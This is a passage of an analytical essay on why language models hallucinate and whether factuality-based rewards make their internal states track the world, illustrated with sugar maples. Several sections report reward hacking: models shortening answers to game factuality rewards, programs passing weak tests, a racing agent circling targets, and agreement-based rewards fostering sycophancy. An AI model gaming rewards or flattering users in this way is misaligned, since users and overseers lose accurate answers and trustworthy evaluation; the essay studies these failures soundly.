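A model can also produce falsehoods that please nobody. Kalai and colleagues explain many of these by connecting two abilities, producing true statements and telling true statements from false ones. They imagine a test in which half of the statements come from the training text, which they assume contains no errors, and half are plausible errors chosen at random. The language model takes the test by accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above a certain threshold. For answers to prompts, they prove that

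$$\text{share of errors generated} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{share of test items misjudged} \;-\; \frac{\max |V|}{\min |E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous answers to a prompt, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is at a threshold of 1 divided by the smallest $|E|$. Pre-training tends to make $\delta$ small, because when $\delta$ is large, just rescaling the model's probabilities would lower its loss.

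For example, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If the model misjudges 10% of the test items and $\delta$ is 0, then at least 20% minus 0.5%, or about 19.5%, of its answers are wrong.

A model can misjudge an item in two ways, and both lead to false output. If it accepts a false answer, it gives that answer a substantial probability and sometimes produces it. If it rejects many true answers, calibration requires it to spread their share of the probability over low-probability answers, nearly all of which are false.

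The earlier rule about birthdays that appear only once in the corpus is a special case, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If many birthdays appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all, and the model has no way to learn them.

The analysis doesn't settle whether these errors are about the world. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, has no semantic notion of truth. It defines a fact as any statement that belongs to the source of the training documents. By that definition, if every document called sugar maples evergreen, a model that said "Sugar maples are deciduous" would be hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues can use either this definition or a semantic one, because they assume that the training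 text is free of errors.

Suppose a model gives the wrong planting year for a maple in a village square, and none of its internal states carried information about that date. The sentence is false, but the model need not have misrepresented the tree internally. This kind of error is compatible with both the view that models track only text and the view that they track the world where the text allows it.

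Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but benchmarks that reward guessing discourage it, and the effect on a whole test can be large. Suppose a test has 100 questions about trees. Two models know the answers to the same 60. For the other 40, one says "I don't know" and the other guesses and is right 30% of the time:

| Points deducted for a wrong answer | Model that admits uncertainty | Model that guesses |
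|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 72 |
| 1 | 60 | 44 |
| 3 | 60 | −12 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Because the score on such a test depends only on whether the answers are right, it rewards truth without discouraging falsehood, and can favour a model that states 28 falsehoods over one that states none.

### Preference pairs from fact checks

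Developers can replace the judge's impression with a check of the facts. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) describes two ways to do this without human labelling. Both estimate how truthful the claims in each answer are and mark the answer with the higher average as preferred. One method compares the claims with reference texts. The other uses the model's confidence, on the assumption that it tends to be higher for true claims.

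The two methods base the reward on very different things. If the reference text is a good forestry handbook, a true claim about sugar maples earns a reward because someone once looked at the trees. If the reward comes from the model's confidence, it need not depend on anything outside the model. A model that was confident that sugar maples are evergreen would become even more likely to say so.

*FLAME* (2024) applies the reference method to biographies. The researchers had a model write ten biographies of each of 495 people and scored each biography with FActScore, which measures the share of its claims that a reference source supports. For each person, they compared all 45 possible pairs of biographies, marked the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred, and discarded ties.

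A biography can win such a comparison and still contain errors. Suppose the preferred answer about sugar maples has nine true sentences and one that falsely calls the trees evergreen. Ordinary DPO makes the whole answer more probable, including the false sentence. *Mask-DPO* (2025) avoids this by labelling individual sentences, so that the model learns only from the correct sentences in preferred answers and the incorrect ones in rejected answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) instead uses true-or-false labels to correct ordinary preference data where preference and factual accuracy conflict.

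Models can exploit these rewards too. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that more accurate answers tend to be shorter, because they leave out false statements. When the researchers used DPO to train a model on pairs of more and less accurate answers, it could pick up on length and produce much shorter answers. "Sugar maples are trees" contains no errors, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know when sugar maples lose their leaves. An automatic checker also makes mistakes. If it wrongly marks "deciduous" as false, the model learns that error just as it would learn a human judge's.

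When this kind of training uses reference texts, it can connect a model's words to maples, though only through what people have written about them. Still, a well-edited handbook is wrong less often than someone judging with three minutes and no internet access.

### Proofs, programs and actions

The most reliable checked rewards are in mathematics and programming, where developers have used them widely since 2025. In a small example from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which had been trained with checked rewards on mathematics and code, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards, since R1's longer reasoning may itself have helped.

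A plausible but invalid proof will rarely get past a proof checker, but the checker tests only whether a conclusion follows from the axioms, not whether a claim about maples is true. If someone added the axiom that all maples are evergreen, the checker would accept a proof that sugar maples are evergreen. Training on proofs may give a model's states functions that concern numbers or valid inference, and a model that reasons well may make better use of what it has read about trees. Neither effect shows that the states it uses for trees have acquired the function of tracking trees.

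Program tests depend on how a computer behaves when it runs the code, which is something outside language. But a test covers only the cases its author thought of. In the study by Wen and colleagues, one incorrect program passed all four tests an evaluator wrote for it, but only 26.8% of the full set for that problem. The researchers had rewarded the model for passing just two simple tests. When they instead required programs to pass every test, more programs were correct.

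Training on action makes the reward depend more directly on the world. A robot learning to tap trees, for example, could be rewarded when sap runs into a bucket. If it mistook holly trees for maples and tapped them, it would get no sap and therefore no reward, even if its explanation convinced people.

A state acquires its function from what actually earns the reward. Wen and colleagues cite a 2016 example in which a boat trained to play a racing game learned to circle and hit the same target repeatedly instead of finishing the race. The boat's success depended on where the targets were, so its states may well have tracked the targets, but training had not selected those states for tracking progress towards the finish. Similarly, a maple-tapping robot whose sensor registers any liquid might learn to fill the bucket with rainwater. Its states would then have the function of finding water rather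 than maples.

If a model is trained in a simulation, the outcome depends on the simulated trees. Designers may have copied these from real trees, which would then influence the reward through the designers, much as they influence a text-only model through writers. A model that learns to act in one setting also gains no function of tracking things that never affect its success there. For example, a robot trained only in summer could tap the right trees without having to track when they lose their leaves.

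### How to measure what accuracy contributed

The judges need not be perfect, as long as training kept a state partly because of its information about leaves. It is hard to tell whether it did. An obvious test, checking whether a model becomes more accurate during preference training, can give both false positives and false negatives.

Suppose users ask a model 100 questions about trees and mention what they believe. They are right in 80 cases and wrong in 20. The model starts by giving true and false answers equally often, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Compare a reward of 1 for agreeing with the user with a reward that adds another 0.5 for a true answer:

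| What the reward depends on | True answers when the user is right | True answers when the user is wrong | True answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agreement only | 88% | 12% | 73% |
| Agreement and truth | 95% | 27% | 82% |

A rise or fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show whether training rewarded truth. Rewarding only agreement with users raises overall accuracy from 50% to 73%, because users are usually right. When the user is wrong, accuracy falls from 50% to 27% even if training also rewards truth, and it would fall to 12% without that reward.

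An informative experiment would compare two copies of the same model, trained on the same questions. For one copy, judges would check the facts before choosing between answers. For the other, researchers would construct rewards that depended on agreement, style and length in the same way, but not on truth. Some questions should be ones that most people get wrong, so that the true answer differs from the popular one.

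Researchers would then look in both copies for the internal state that carries information about leaf fall, change it, and measure how much the answers change. If the state influenced the answers more in the copy whose judges checked the facts, then its information about leaf fall helped earn the reward, which helps explain why training strengthened that influence.

No study described here does all of this. The regression by Sharma and colleagues separates truthfulness from agreement in people's choices, but it doesn't examine what a model learned from those choices. Wen and colleagues compared a reward for apparent correctness with a reward for actual correctness, but measured the effect on outputs, not on the state that produced them. Liang and colleagues measured beliefs and claims separately, but didn't train a copy whose reward depended on the truth.

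A positive result would leave open whether the state represents the trees or the judges' opinions of them, but a negative result would be more decisive. If the leaf-fall state had the same influence in both copies, the judges' attention to the facts would have added nothing to it, and the argument from post-training would fail for leaves, no matter how often the model was right about them.
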